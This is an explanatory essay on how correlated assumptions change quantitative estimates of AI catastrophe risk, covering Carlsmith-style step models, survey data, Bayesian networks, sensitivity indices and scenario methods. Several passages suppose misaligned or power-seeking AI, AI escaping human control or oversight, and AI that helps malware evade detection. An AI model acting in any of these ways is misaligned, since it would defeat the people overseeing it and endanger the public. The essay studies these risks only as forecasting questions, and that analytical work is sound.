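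Froolow wrote in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For instance, if the first AGI were a copy of a human brain, alignment might be easy because the system would have human values, so an analyst couldn't draw an answer about alignment without knowing how the AGI was built. But in the forum discussion, Froolow thought the correlations were too weak to undermine the conclusion. In a table of correlations between the six questions, few were statistically significant, and most of those involved whether alignment is easy. Froolow had also merged some steps, leaving four, and still found that low-risk worlds were common.

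The lack of significant correlations is only weak evidence that the answers were unrelated, though. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the usual level, and six questions make 15 pairs. If the answers to each question average 70 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and every pair has a correlation of 0.25, then by the covariance formula each pair raises the average product by about 4.6 percent. Together the 15 pairs raise it by about 69 percent, before counting links among three or more answers. Correlations too weak to be individually significant could therefore explain most of the 80 percent increase.

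Froolow's other defence was that an error of about 50 percent is small when people are uncertain about the risk by a factor of ten or more. This is reasonable for the headline figure, since both 1.6 and 2.3 percent are below 3 percent, which the Future Fund had given as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. The defence is less convincing for the simple mean, which is well below the fund's own estimate of 15 percent if the answers are mixed and above it if they are not.

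Other choices mattered more than the links between beliefs. Switching from the geometric to the simple mean multiplied the synthetic result by six. When Froolow removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

Asking people about the risk directly made an even larger difference. The geometric mean of their direct answers was 23.2 percent, ten times the 2.3 percent from multiplying their answers to the steps. A few tiny products may have pulled the lower figure down. Respondents may also have forgotten to assume that the earlier steps held, as Carlsmith feared, or thought of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

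### Does mixing remove errors or real structure?

The commenter who proposed the test also asked whether people's answers are linked mostly because of errors in reasoning or because the dangers are really connected. Mixing the answers might usefully remove links that come from errors, but it destroys useful information if the connections are real.

But mixing doesn't correct errors that affect all of someone's answers, such as general pessimism or a habit of staying near 50 percent because anything else feels overconfident. A pessimistic respondent still contributes six probabilities that are too high, and mixing only spreads them across different forecasts.

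Mixing also breaks the conditional reasoning that makes Carlsmith's model valid. For example, one respondent may think alignment will be hard only if progress is sudden. When the survey then asks whether people could contain a misaligned AI, this person pictures containing it after a sudden leap. Another respondent expects gradual progress and pictures a weaker AI. A synthetic forecast may multiply the first person's answer on alignment by the second person's answer on containment, although the two answers are about different scenarios.

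Multiplying each person's own answers together therefore gives a better guide to what the respondents believe. It does not necessarily give a better guide to the actual risk, since the respondents were volunteers from websites where many people already worry about AI. If there is evidence that general pessimism has inflated everyone's answers, an analyst should adjust those answers directly.

### What if alignment comes first?

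In a later essay, Froolow changed the structure of the model, which lowered the estimated risk. Carlsmith's model covers whether AI gets past six hurdles, but not whether something else happens first. In Froolow's new model, the outcome depended on whether a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic came first. If alignment was solved first, AI could no longer get out of control.

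The typical respondent expected any catastrophe to come in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, but about a fifth expected alignment first. An analyst who used only the typical dates would miss this possibility and conclude that alignment comes too late. Froolow simulated thousands of races between the two with dates drawn from the survey, and kept the probabilities of the steps fixed so that only the change in structure could affect the result. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. Part of this reduction came from races in which another disaster happened first.

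The race may have the same problem as the synthetic forecasts. Froolow drew the dates at random, so a race could combine one person's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment. Both dates partly depend on when AGI arrives, so people who expect one early probably expect the other early too. In an extreme case where everyone expected alignment exactly five years after the catastrophe but disagreed about the decade, alignment should never win, yet with mixed dates it would win many of the races. The true reduction may therefore be smaller than a third.

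The order of events is separate from correlation. Keeping each person's answers together would not have shown that alignment might come first, because none of the six questions was about dates. An analyst could handle every link in Carlsmith's model correctly and still overestimate the risk by ignoring the order of events.

### Survival stories and layers of protection

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), approaches the same risk from the opposite direction, by asking what could save humanity. It describes four layers of protection:

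- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The philosophers multiply together the chances of each layer failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every chance is 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. They also argue that the challenges facing each layer are structurally independent of those facing the others.

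Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that the layers are independent and contrasts them with protections against Covid. A government can close its borders whether or not people wash their hands. But people may well need AI to oversee very powerful AI, and this oversight works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned.

Grossi starts with a 50 percent chance that oversight works and assumes that half of this chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight has only a 25 percent chance of working and a 75 percent chance of failing. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375 percent. This is 50 percent higher than the original 6.25 percent, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly 33 percent. If a third of the remaining chance depends on a research ban, which by then has also failed, oversight has about a 16.7 percent chance of working. The risk then rises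 to about 10.4 percent, two-thirds higher than the original.

This doesn't show that the philosophers' formula is wrong, because the formula already uses the chance that oversight fails given that the other layers have failed. Someone who chose 50 percent with that condition in mind would have no reason to change the answer. Grossi's criticism applies to people who choose 50 percent because they know nothing about oversight in general, but forget to imagine a world without aligned AI. Carlsmith warned about this mistake. The size of the correction is also somewhat arbitrary, since it comes from treating two or three kinds of oversight as equally likely, a method Grossi acknowledges is controversial.

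A different kind of link, in which a failed attempt at one layer weakens another, is harder to include in the formula. Grossi suggests that trying to ban AI research and failing could leave humanity worse off than never trying. Research would lose its funding, but AI might still become powerful by improving itself, and by then the methods for controlling it would be out of date.

The number of layers can matter more than the links between them. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of yet. If that layer also has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk halves to 3.1 percent. With four such unknown layers instead of one, it would be 0.39 percent.

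### The level of one risk and the order of several

Accounting for links between assumptions in these models raised the estimate of a single risk by about 40 to 80 percent. An increase of that size could reverse a close ranking if it affected only one risk. But links can also raise estimates of other risks, as they did for misuse in one version of the invented example. None of these calculations tests whether misalignment would move up or down the ranking.

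Froolow's race came closest, because it separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Respondents put the total risk from AI at 17.8 percent, with 9.7 points from out-of-control AI and about 8 from deliberate use. The model considered deliberate use only after AI had caused a catastrophe, so anything that made such catastrophes rarer would lower both risks by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

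Carlsmith is more worried about misalignment than most people at Anthropic, and so expects to disagree with colleagues about how much to emphasise it relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimated several risks in one model. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, it gave about a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, and about 6 percent for all other AGI-related catastrophes. These estimates are so close that an error as large as the one in Froolow's synthetic forecasts would determine which was larger, if it affected only one of them.

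## How can linked beliefs be varied together in a model?

An analyst can vary linked beliefs together in several ways. The simple methods need only a spreadsheet, but they don't specify how likely each combination of beliefs is. More demanding methods do, but they require numbers that few people can supply with confidence.

### Two-way tables

The simplest extension of one-way analysis is to change two parameters at once and leave the rest at their central values. In the invented example, where a misalignment catastrophe requires hard alignment, fast takeoff and state failure, an analyst could vary the parameters for hard alignment and fast takeoff together and note which risk ranks first.

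| | Fast = 0.1 | Fast = 0.3 | Fast = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard = 0.1 | Misuse | Misuse | Power concentration |
| Hard = 0.3 | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Hard = 0.5 | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment |

Misuse ranked first in every one-way run, but it doesn't rank first in two corners of this table. If alignment is probably easy and takeoff fast, power concentration leads narrowly, by 0.0675 to 0.064. If both values are high, misalignment leads by 0.100 to 0.064. Which corner matters more depends on how the beliefs are linked. Byrnes's argument about a simple core of intelligence makes the misalignment corner more likely, while Lifland's argument about returns to research favours the power concentration corner. The table gives both corners equal space, regardless of which is more likely.

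Health researchers have used this method to study the cost-effectiveness of lung cancer screening for smokers, stroke treatments and a possible vaccine against human papillomavirus. Qian and Mahdi class it as a local method, which explores only values near the starting ones and so works best for linear models. Four parameters make six pairs, and the six tables together cover 33 of the 81 combinations. They leave out the worried and unworried bundles because those change more than two beliefs.

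### Moving one belief and letting the others follow

In conditional shifting, the analyst changes one belief, for example by assuming that alignment is hard, and then revises their other beliefs as they would if they learned that this was true. One-way analysis keeps the other beliefs the same.

Suppose a person gives the worried and unworried worldviews a 50 percent chance each, and then learns that alignment is hard. The worried worldview gave this a chance of 0.5 and the unworried one gave it 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the person's credence in the worried worldview should become

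0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83.

The new weights also change the other beliefs. The chance of a fast takeoff rises from 0.30 to 0.43, because it is 0.5 in the worldview that now has a weight of 0.83 and 0.1 in the other. The chance of state failure rises from 0.40 to 0.53 in the same way.

Multiplying 0.43 by 0.53 would give a misalignment risk of about 0.23, which is slightly too low. Fast takeoff and state failure are still linked, since the person isn't yet certain which worldview is right. The correct method calculates the risk inside each worldview and then averages:

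0.83 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.253.

One-way analysis sets "hard" to 1 and leaves the other values unchanged, which gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, less than half as much. Misalignment ranks first either way, but the choice of method can also change the ranking, as it does if the person learns that states will fail.

| What the person learns | Other beliefs | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
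|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | Stay fixed | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Alignment is hard | Follow | 0.253 | 0.085 | 0 |
| States will fail | Stay fixed | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.0315 |
| States will fail | Follow | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.0315 |

If we learn that states will fail but hold our other beliefs fixed, misuse still ranks well above misalignment. Updating those beliefs too moves misalignment above misuse, because state failure is also evidence for the worldview in which alignment is hard and takeoff is fast.

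The method needs an estimate of how much each belief changes when each of the others changes, which means 12 estimates for four beliefs and 90 for ten. These estimates must also be consistent. For example, a person who thinks hard alignment makes a fast takeoff more likely must also think a fast takeoff makes hard alignment more likely. Deriving the estimates from worldviews guarantees consistency, but it assumes that the worldviews account for all the links between beliefs.

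### Drawing whole respondents

If the same people have answered every question, the analyst can run the model once for each person, using all of that person's answers, without stating any correlations. In Froolow's survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the average risk from 9.6 to 17.3 percent.

Engineers use a similar approach when they have records of a system's inputs and outputs. Many methods for linked inputs first convert them into independent ones, which requires knowing how the inputs depend on each other. *Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs* (Liu and Choe, 2018) estimates each input's importance from the records, without that knowledge.

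Drawing whole respondents limits the model to combinations of beliefs found in the sample. If nobody in a small survey combines easy alignment with weak governments, the model never tests that combination. The method also misses links within a person's own beliefs. For someone who gives the two worldviews equal chances, it would put misalignment risk at 0.036 instead of 0.076. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask for conditional probabilities, which Carlsmith's steps use.

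### Drawing linked values with a copula

An analyst without a survey can state how strongly the beliefs are linked and let a computer draw combinations. The usual tool is a copula, a rule for drawing several quantities together without changing how often each one takes each of its values. The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, works in three steps:

1. The computer draws one number for each belief from a bell curve, with the correlations that the analyst has chosen.
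2. It converts each number into a percentile. A number higher than 90 percent of draws becomes the 90th percentile.
3. It looks up that percentile in the analyst's own distribution for the belief, and runs the model with the values it finds.

If alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are positively linked, a run with alignment difficulty at its 90th percentile will probably have a high takeoff speed too. After thousands of runs, the analyst can compare the average risks or count how often each risk ranks first.

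An analyst can vary linked beliefs together by drawing correlated numbers from bell curves and converting each number into a value for one belief. This requires a distribution for each belief and a correlation for each pair. The correlation between the bell-curve numbers usually differs from the correlation between the beliefs, and *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) gives the equation that relates them. For example, if each belief has only a low and a high value, equally likely, a correlation of 0.5 between the bell-curve numbers produces a correlation of only 0.33 between the beliefs. To get 0.5 between the beliefs, the analyst has to enter 0.71.

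Some sets of correlations are impossible. If alignment difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 with both takeoff speed and state failure, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. An analyst who chooses each number separately may easily enter an impossible value, such as 0.3.

Ehre and colleagues also note that this kind of copula doesn't capture dependence among three or more inputs beyond what the dependence between pairs implies. In the invented example, that extra dependence changes the average misalignment risk. If either exactly one or all three of "hard", "fast" and "fail" have their high values, with the four possible combinations equally likely, every pair is uncorrelated and the risk averages 0.044. If exactly two or none have high values, again with four equally likely combinations, every pair is still uncorrelated but the risk averages 0.028. A Gaussian copula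 with zero correlations gives 0.036 and can't represent either pattern.

### Networks of conditional probabilities

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item has a table giving its probability under every combination of its direct causes. The two-worldview example is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from "worldview" to "hard", "fast" and "fail".

A network reduces the number of probabilities an analyst has to estimate when a few causes explain most of the links between beliefs. A full joint distribution for ten yes-or-no beliefs needs 1,023 probabilities. If one yes-or-no cause explains all the links, the analyst needs only 21, one for the cause and two for each belief. But the analyst has to decide what that cause is. Byrnes would choose a simple core of intelligence, and Lifland would choose the returns to research. Someone who is unsure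 can include both causes and give each a probability.

The arrows also let an analyst distinguish learning about something from changing it. In the example, learning that states will fail raises the chance of hard alignment, but abolishing an AI regulator doesn't. To represent such an action, the analyst cuts the arrow into state failure before changing the value of state failure, so that the other beliefs don't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for these calculations.

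*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the main drawbacks of these networks. The tables can grow exponentially with the number of causes, so an item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which are common in AI policy. For example, an accident can lead to regulation, which slows development and makes the next accident less likely.

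### Asking forecasters for conditional probabilities

The most thorough attempt to collect such numbers about AI is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that leads through a few such events to extinction.

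Forecasters in the main survey first gave an overall chance of extinction. Then, for each event, they gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. The survey checked that the three numbers were compatible. For example, a 20 percent chance of the event and a 10 percent chance of extinction if it happens imply at least a 2 percent chance of extinction, so the overall chance cannot be 1 percent.

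This links each event to extinction but doesn't link the events to each other. To do that, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events happening or not. Seven of the superforecasters gave a probability for each combination, adding up to 100 percent, and the chance of extinction if that combination occurred. Each person's answers form a full joint distribution, so they include the links between beliefs that ordinary surveys miss.

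On average, these superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.94 percent. Their estimate rose to 6.21 percent if two of the events happened: experts judging that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at fairly low cost, and AI unintentionally killing more than a million people without an effective response. They gave a 2.82 percent chance that both would happen. Their risk estimate was 10.7 times the starting figure if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did.

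In two earlier surveys, superforecasters gave the first event a probability of about 39 percent and the second about 6 percent. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be about 2.3 percent, close to the 2.82 percent they later gave. But the surveys took place at different times and averaged the answers differently, so the comparison is too rough to show whether the forecasters thought the events were linked.

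The two camps sometimes disagreed about the direction of a link. One question was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. A "yes" raised the average worried expert's estimate of extinction risk to 1.5 times its previous value but lowered the average superforecaster's to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took a "yes" to mean there was probably no AGI at all. Only six experts and eight superforecasters answered, but the result suggests that a model shouldn't use the same correlation for everybody.

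Asking such questions may also change the answers. Between the main survey and the one on combinations, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their overall estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios could explain this. Carlsmith discusses a related worry, that assigning conditional probabilities to many steps invites biases, but points out that using very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

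The work is also laborious. Forecasters in the main survey were told to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and ten events would have 1,024 combinations instead of 16. Forecasting websites offer a version that takes less work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, four of the study's events, and extinction conditional on each event. Metaculus also lets people forecast a number or a date both if a condition is met and if it isn't, according to *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*. Such a question could ask how many years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence if alignment proves hard, and how many if it proves easy.

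*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests another approach, in which a reader keeps someone else's breakdown of a problem but fills in their own probabilities. If the reader still reaches a different answer, the disagreement must be about the probabilities.

### Sharing out importance among linked beliefs

Once beliefs vary together, it is harder to work out how much each one matters. The standard measures are Sobol indices, which are shares of the variance in a model's result. An input's first-order index is the share that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every other input:

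S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y)

T₁ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X₁)] / Var(Y).

When inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. The difference between an input's two indices measures how much it matters through interactions with other inputs. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur, 2022) gives the indices for the Ishigami function, the wavy test case in which a tornado diagram can miss the third input. That input has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.244, so it matters only in combination with another input.

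Correlation makes this reading unreliable. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Learning X₁ also reveals something about X₂, so each extra unit of X₁ raises the expected value of Y by 1.5. X₁ therefore accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of the variance, which gives it a first-order index of 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. If X₂ is known instead, the variance left in Y is 0.75, so the total index of X₁ is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25.

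The same is true of X₂. The first-order indices therefore add up to 1.5 and the total indices to 0.5. Each input's total index is smaller than its first-order index, so the difference between them can't measure interactions, which this model doesn't have. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use overlapping circles to explain a similar problem in linear regression. Here the overlap is half the variance, which the first-order indices count twice and the total indices leave out.

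The Shapley effect shares the overlap equally. It comes from a 1953 method by Lloyd Shapley for dividing a group's gains among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, notes how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages over every possible order. X₁ explains 0.75 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1. They take a lot of computation because ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but software can use a random sample of the orders.

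The most useful index depends on the decision. In the two-worldview example, learning the correct value of "hard", "fast" or "fail" reveals which worldview is right and removes all the uncertainty about misalignment risk. Each belief has a first-order index of 1, a total index of 0 and a Shapley effect of one third, which is an equal share. A funder who can afford to study only one belief should look at the first-order index, since resolving any of the three would remove all the uncertainty.

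A belief can get a positive Shapley effect without affecting the risk. If misuse potential moved with the other three beliefs, each of the four would get a quarter, even though misuse potential isn't in the formula for misalignment. Ehre and colleagues therefore report two figures for each input, one that includes its links to other inputs and one that covers only its own influence through the model.

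An analyst ranking risks mainly wants to know which beliefs decide whether one risk exceeds another. Il Idrissi and colleagues adapt Shapley effects to measure which inputs determine whether a result crosses a threshold, such as the level at which a river overflows. An analyst could apply their method to the difference between misalignment and misuse risk, with zero as the threshold.

### False precision and bounds

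Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They discuss two recent approaches. In one, researchers break an attack into steps, fit a distribution to experts' estimates and draw values from it. In the other, which comes closer to what linked beliefs require, researchers use a Bayesian network to judge whether AI-enabled cyber threats cross a danger threshold.

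*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) combines forecasts of when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent, which analysts often treat separately. Both forecasts are about capability, though, and no AI risk model from 2025 or 2026 seems to draw alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, state competence and misuse potential from one joint distribution.

A good argument against modeling how beliefs are linked is that it requires many correlations, most of which nobody has measured. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra numbers may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. A model with invented correlations may also look more rigorous than a simple one without being any more accurate.

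Asking an expert for "the correlation" between hard alignment and fast takeoff is ambiguous. In the two-worldview example, the probabilities of the two always rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, but the correlation between the events themselves is only 0.19. The expert could reasonably give either number. It is clearer to ask how likely a fast takeoff is if alignment is hard, and how likely it is if alignment is easy. In this example, the answers would be 43 and 24 percent.

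Running the model with zero, moderate and strong correlations shows whether the ranking changes. This is better than leaving the correlations out, which doesn't solve the problem because it amounts to setting them all to zero. The table shows the results for the invented example, using correlations between the chances. It has two columns for misuse risk because misuse potential may or may not belong in the package of linked beliefs.

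| Correlation | Misalignment | Misuse, if misuse potential is fixed | Misuse, if misuse potential is linked too | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.0315 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.0285 |
| 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.0261 |

If misuse potential is equally linked to the other beliefs, misuse ranks first in every row, and the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation. If misuse potential is not linked to them, misalignment overtakes misuse once the correlation passes 0.7. The analyst can then ask experts whether people who expect hard alignment, fast takeoff and weak governments have good reason to expect AI to help attackers more as well. That question is easier to discuss than whether a correlation is 0.6 or 0.8.

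The analyst should also try negative links. A link of −0.5 between hard alignment and fast takeoff is enough to move power concentration ahead of misalignment into second place, which would matter to a funder who supports work on only two of the three risks.

Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar test for whole models. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three interventions is best, and for many decisions that answer matters more than the exact figures. But every model in the comparison could contain the same mistake. For example, the runs in the table all use the same three formulas, so comparing them can't show whether a misalignment catastrophe requires a fast takeoff.

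## How are worldviews turned into scenarios, and what can go wrong?

An analyst who can't supply a correlation for every pair of beliefs can still test a few complete worldview bundles. Planners usually add a short story about how the values in a bundle come about together, and call the result a scenario. Choosing which bundles to test is difficult. The worried and unworried bundles so far have been based on judgement alone, but researchers have several more systematic ways to build them.

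### Grouping people by their answers

The most direct method is to group survey respondents by their answers, which requires everyone to answer every question. With k-means, a common algorithm, the analyst chooses a number of groups, say two, and the computer picks two respondents at random as starting centres. It assigns each respondent to the centre whose answers are closest to theirs, moves each centre to the average answers of its group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. Each final centre is a bundle, with one value for every question.

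K-means always returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even if opinion varies smoothly and there are no camps. A group's average can also match nobody's views, as when half the group is sure that alignment is hard, half is sure that it is easy, and the average is fifty-fifty. The analyst can avoid this by using the answers of the respondent closest to the average. Without a survey that covers all four beliefs, people who build AI scenarios mostly rely on experts to judge which assumptions fit together.

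### Striking out inconsistent pairs

In morphological analysis, the analyst lists every combination of assumptions and removes any that contain an inconsistent pair. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible futures for human technology, scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejects any pair that scores 0 or 1. The table applies the same scale to the four beliefs, using invented scores.

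| Pair of beliefs | Both true | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, fast takeoff | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard alignment, weak states | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard alignment, high misuse potential | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast takeoff, weak states | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fast takeoff, high misuse potential | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weak states, high misuse potential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

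Fast takeoff with competent states scores 1 because even a capable government would have little time to respond. Fast takeoff with low misuse potential scores 1 because AI far beyond human ability would probably be useful to attackers. Removing every bundle that contains either pair leaves 10 of the 16. The worried and unworried bundles remain, as does the mixture in which alignment is easy but the other three beliefs are worrying. An analyst who thinks a competent government would have prepared for a fast takeoff might raise the first pair's score to 2, which brings back two bundles.

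Scoring pairs of assumptions takes far less work than judging whole combinations, but it can miss a conflict that appears only when three assumptions are combined.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a version of the method to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 14 questions about the future, each with three or four possible answers, which allow about 15 million combinations. Experts and others interested in AI risk scored each answer separately for impact (42 responses) and likelihood (79 responses). The researchers averaged the scores for each pair of answers, kept 1,120 pairs and used k-means to sort them into four groups, which became four scenarios. In "Emergence", for example, a fast takeoff during an arms race produces power-seeking AI within 20 years. In "Balancing Act", AI develops slowly over more than 40 years and misuse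 is the main danger.

K-means grouped the pairs by how similar their scores were, not by whether one assumption supports another. A fast takeoff and an arms race had nearly the same impact score (0.88 and 0.86), so they could end up in the same scenario even if neither made the other more likely. Kilian and colleagues also looked for correlations, and found one cluster with fast takeoff, weak governance and influence-seeking AI, and another with long timelines and strong governance. These clusters resemble the worried and unworried bundles. But some of the correlations are as high as 0.994, which seems implausibly high for people's opinions and may be largely a result of the averaging.

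The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, stayed closer to the standard method in a project it finished in April 2025. It reduced 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether a reliable alignment method exists. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team struck out pairs and triplets of answers it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not see AI as urgent enough. Ruling out one such pair removes a quarter of the combinations. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

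The team chose parameters that were as causally independent as possible, so its scenarios show little about how linked beliefs change together. It left out sudden takeoff as a separate parameter because it thought sudden takeoff would mainly make misalignment more likely. A test of whole worldviews should examine that link, among other things.

### Scoring how assumptions support each other

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balances in 2006. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that analysts use published research, experts or their own experience to score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or inhibits each state of another. They score each direction separately, so takeoff speed can have a stronger effect on governments than governments have on it.

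The next table gives invented scores for how each row's assumption affects each column's. The opposite assumption has the opposite effect, so a slow takeoff contributes −2 to weak states.

| Effect of | Hard alignment | Fast takeoff | Weak states | High misuse potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | – | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fast takeoff | +1 | – | +2 | +2 |
| Weak states | 0 | +1 | – | 0 |
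| High misuse potential | 0 | 0 | −1 | – |

To test a bundle, the analyst takes each assumption and adds up the effects of the other three on it. In the worried bundle, fast takeoff contributes +2 to weak states, and high misuse potential contributes −1, because early attacks might spur governments to act. The total is +1, so weak states fit the rest of the bundle. A bundle is consistent if all four of its assumptions pass this check. Of the 16 bundles, only the worried and unworried ones are consistent.

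This result depends on one disputed number, the +1 from fast takeoff to hard alignment, which is based on Byrnes's argument about a simple core of intelligence. Someone who accepts Lifland's argument about returns to research would enter −1 instead. The two consistent bundles would then be (1) easy alignment, fast takeoff, weak states and high misuse potential, and (2) hard alignment, slow takeoff, competent states and low misuse potential. An analyst should run the method with both numbers. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains software for tables too large to check by hand.

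Climate researchers have a longer record with scenarios. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios based on four storylines, and researchers later developed a set based on five. When researchers applied cross-impact balances to both sets, they could rank possible futures by consistency. They warned that planners who rely on intuition may study only some of the futures that matter for policy. They also found behaviour that had not been obvious before they included social factors such as the quality of governance. This is a good reason to keep state competence in AI scenarios, even though it is hard to measure.

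### Looking for the assumptions that make a plan fail

Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010, starts with a plan and ends with scenarios. According to Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, the analyst runs a model with many combinations of assumptions, marks the runs in which the plan fails, and uses an algorithm to find a simple region of assumptions that contains many of the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the region. Density is the share of runs inside the region that are failures.

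In the invented example, a plan that puts misuse first counts as failing if another risk is larger than misuse, which happens in 27 of the 81 combinations.

| Region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast = 0.5 | 27 | 20 | 74% | 74% |
| Fast = 0.5, misuse potential at most 0.16 | 18 | 15 | 56% | 83% |
| Fast = 0.5, hard = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 33% | 100% |

A likely fast takeoff is the best single predictor that putting misuse first is wrong. When alignment is also hard, putting misuse first is always wrong, but this combination misses two-thirds of the cases where it is wrong, partly because power concentration is the largest risk in nine of the 20 such cases with a fast takeoff. Varying one assumption at a time around the central values did not reveal this pattern.

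The analyst can find these regions without knowing how likely any combination is, but does need to define failure. If the plan counts as failing only when another risk exceeds misuse by more than 0.02, the number of failures drops from 27 to 14. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, point out that people with different goals may not agree on one threshold, and propose a version of the method that compares several outcomes at once.

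### Choosing a priority without agreed weights

Scenario discovery is part of robust decision-making, an approach developed at the RAND Corporation for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it, people frame a decision, run the options through many futures, find where each option does badly, and compare the trade-offs. They then revise the options and repeat. They want an option that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is best in none.

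Regret is a common way to measure this. An option's regret in a scenario is the best available payoff minus that option's payoff. This example assumes that a grant removes the same small share of whichever risk it targets, so its payoff is proportional to the size of that risk. In the worried bundle, misalignment risk is 0.150 and misuse risk is 0.096, so funding misuse work has a regret of 0.054. In the unworried bundle, misalignment risk is 0.002 and misuse risk is 0.032, so funding misalignment work has a regret of 0.030.

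| Work on | Regret if worried bundle is right | Regret if unworried bundle is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Misuse | 0.054 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Power concentration | 0.1125 | 0.0185 | 0.1125 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the funder must pick one risk, that option is misalignment, but splitting the money lowers the largest regret further. With 64 percent on misalignment and 36 percent on misuse, the regret is about 0.019 in either bundle. Averaging the payoffs would instead favour spending everything on one risk, unless the returns to each kind of work diminish. RAND researchers compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 possible futures and similarly found that combining the two was the most robust policy, including by the minimax regret rule.

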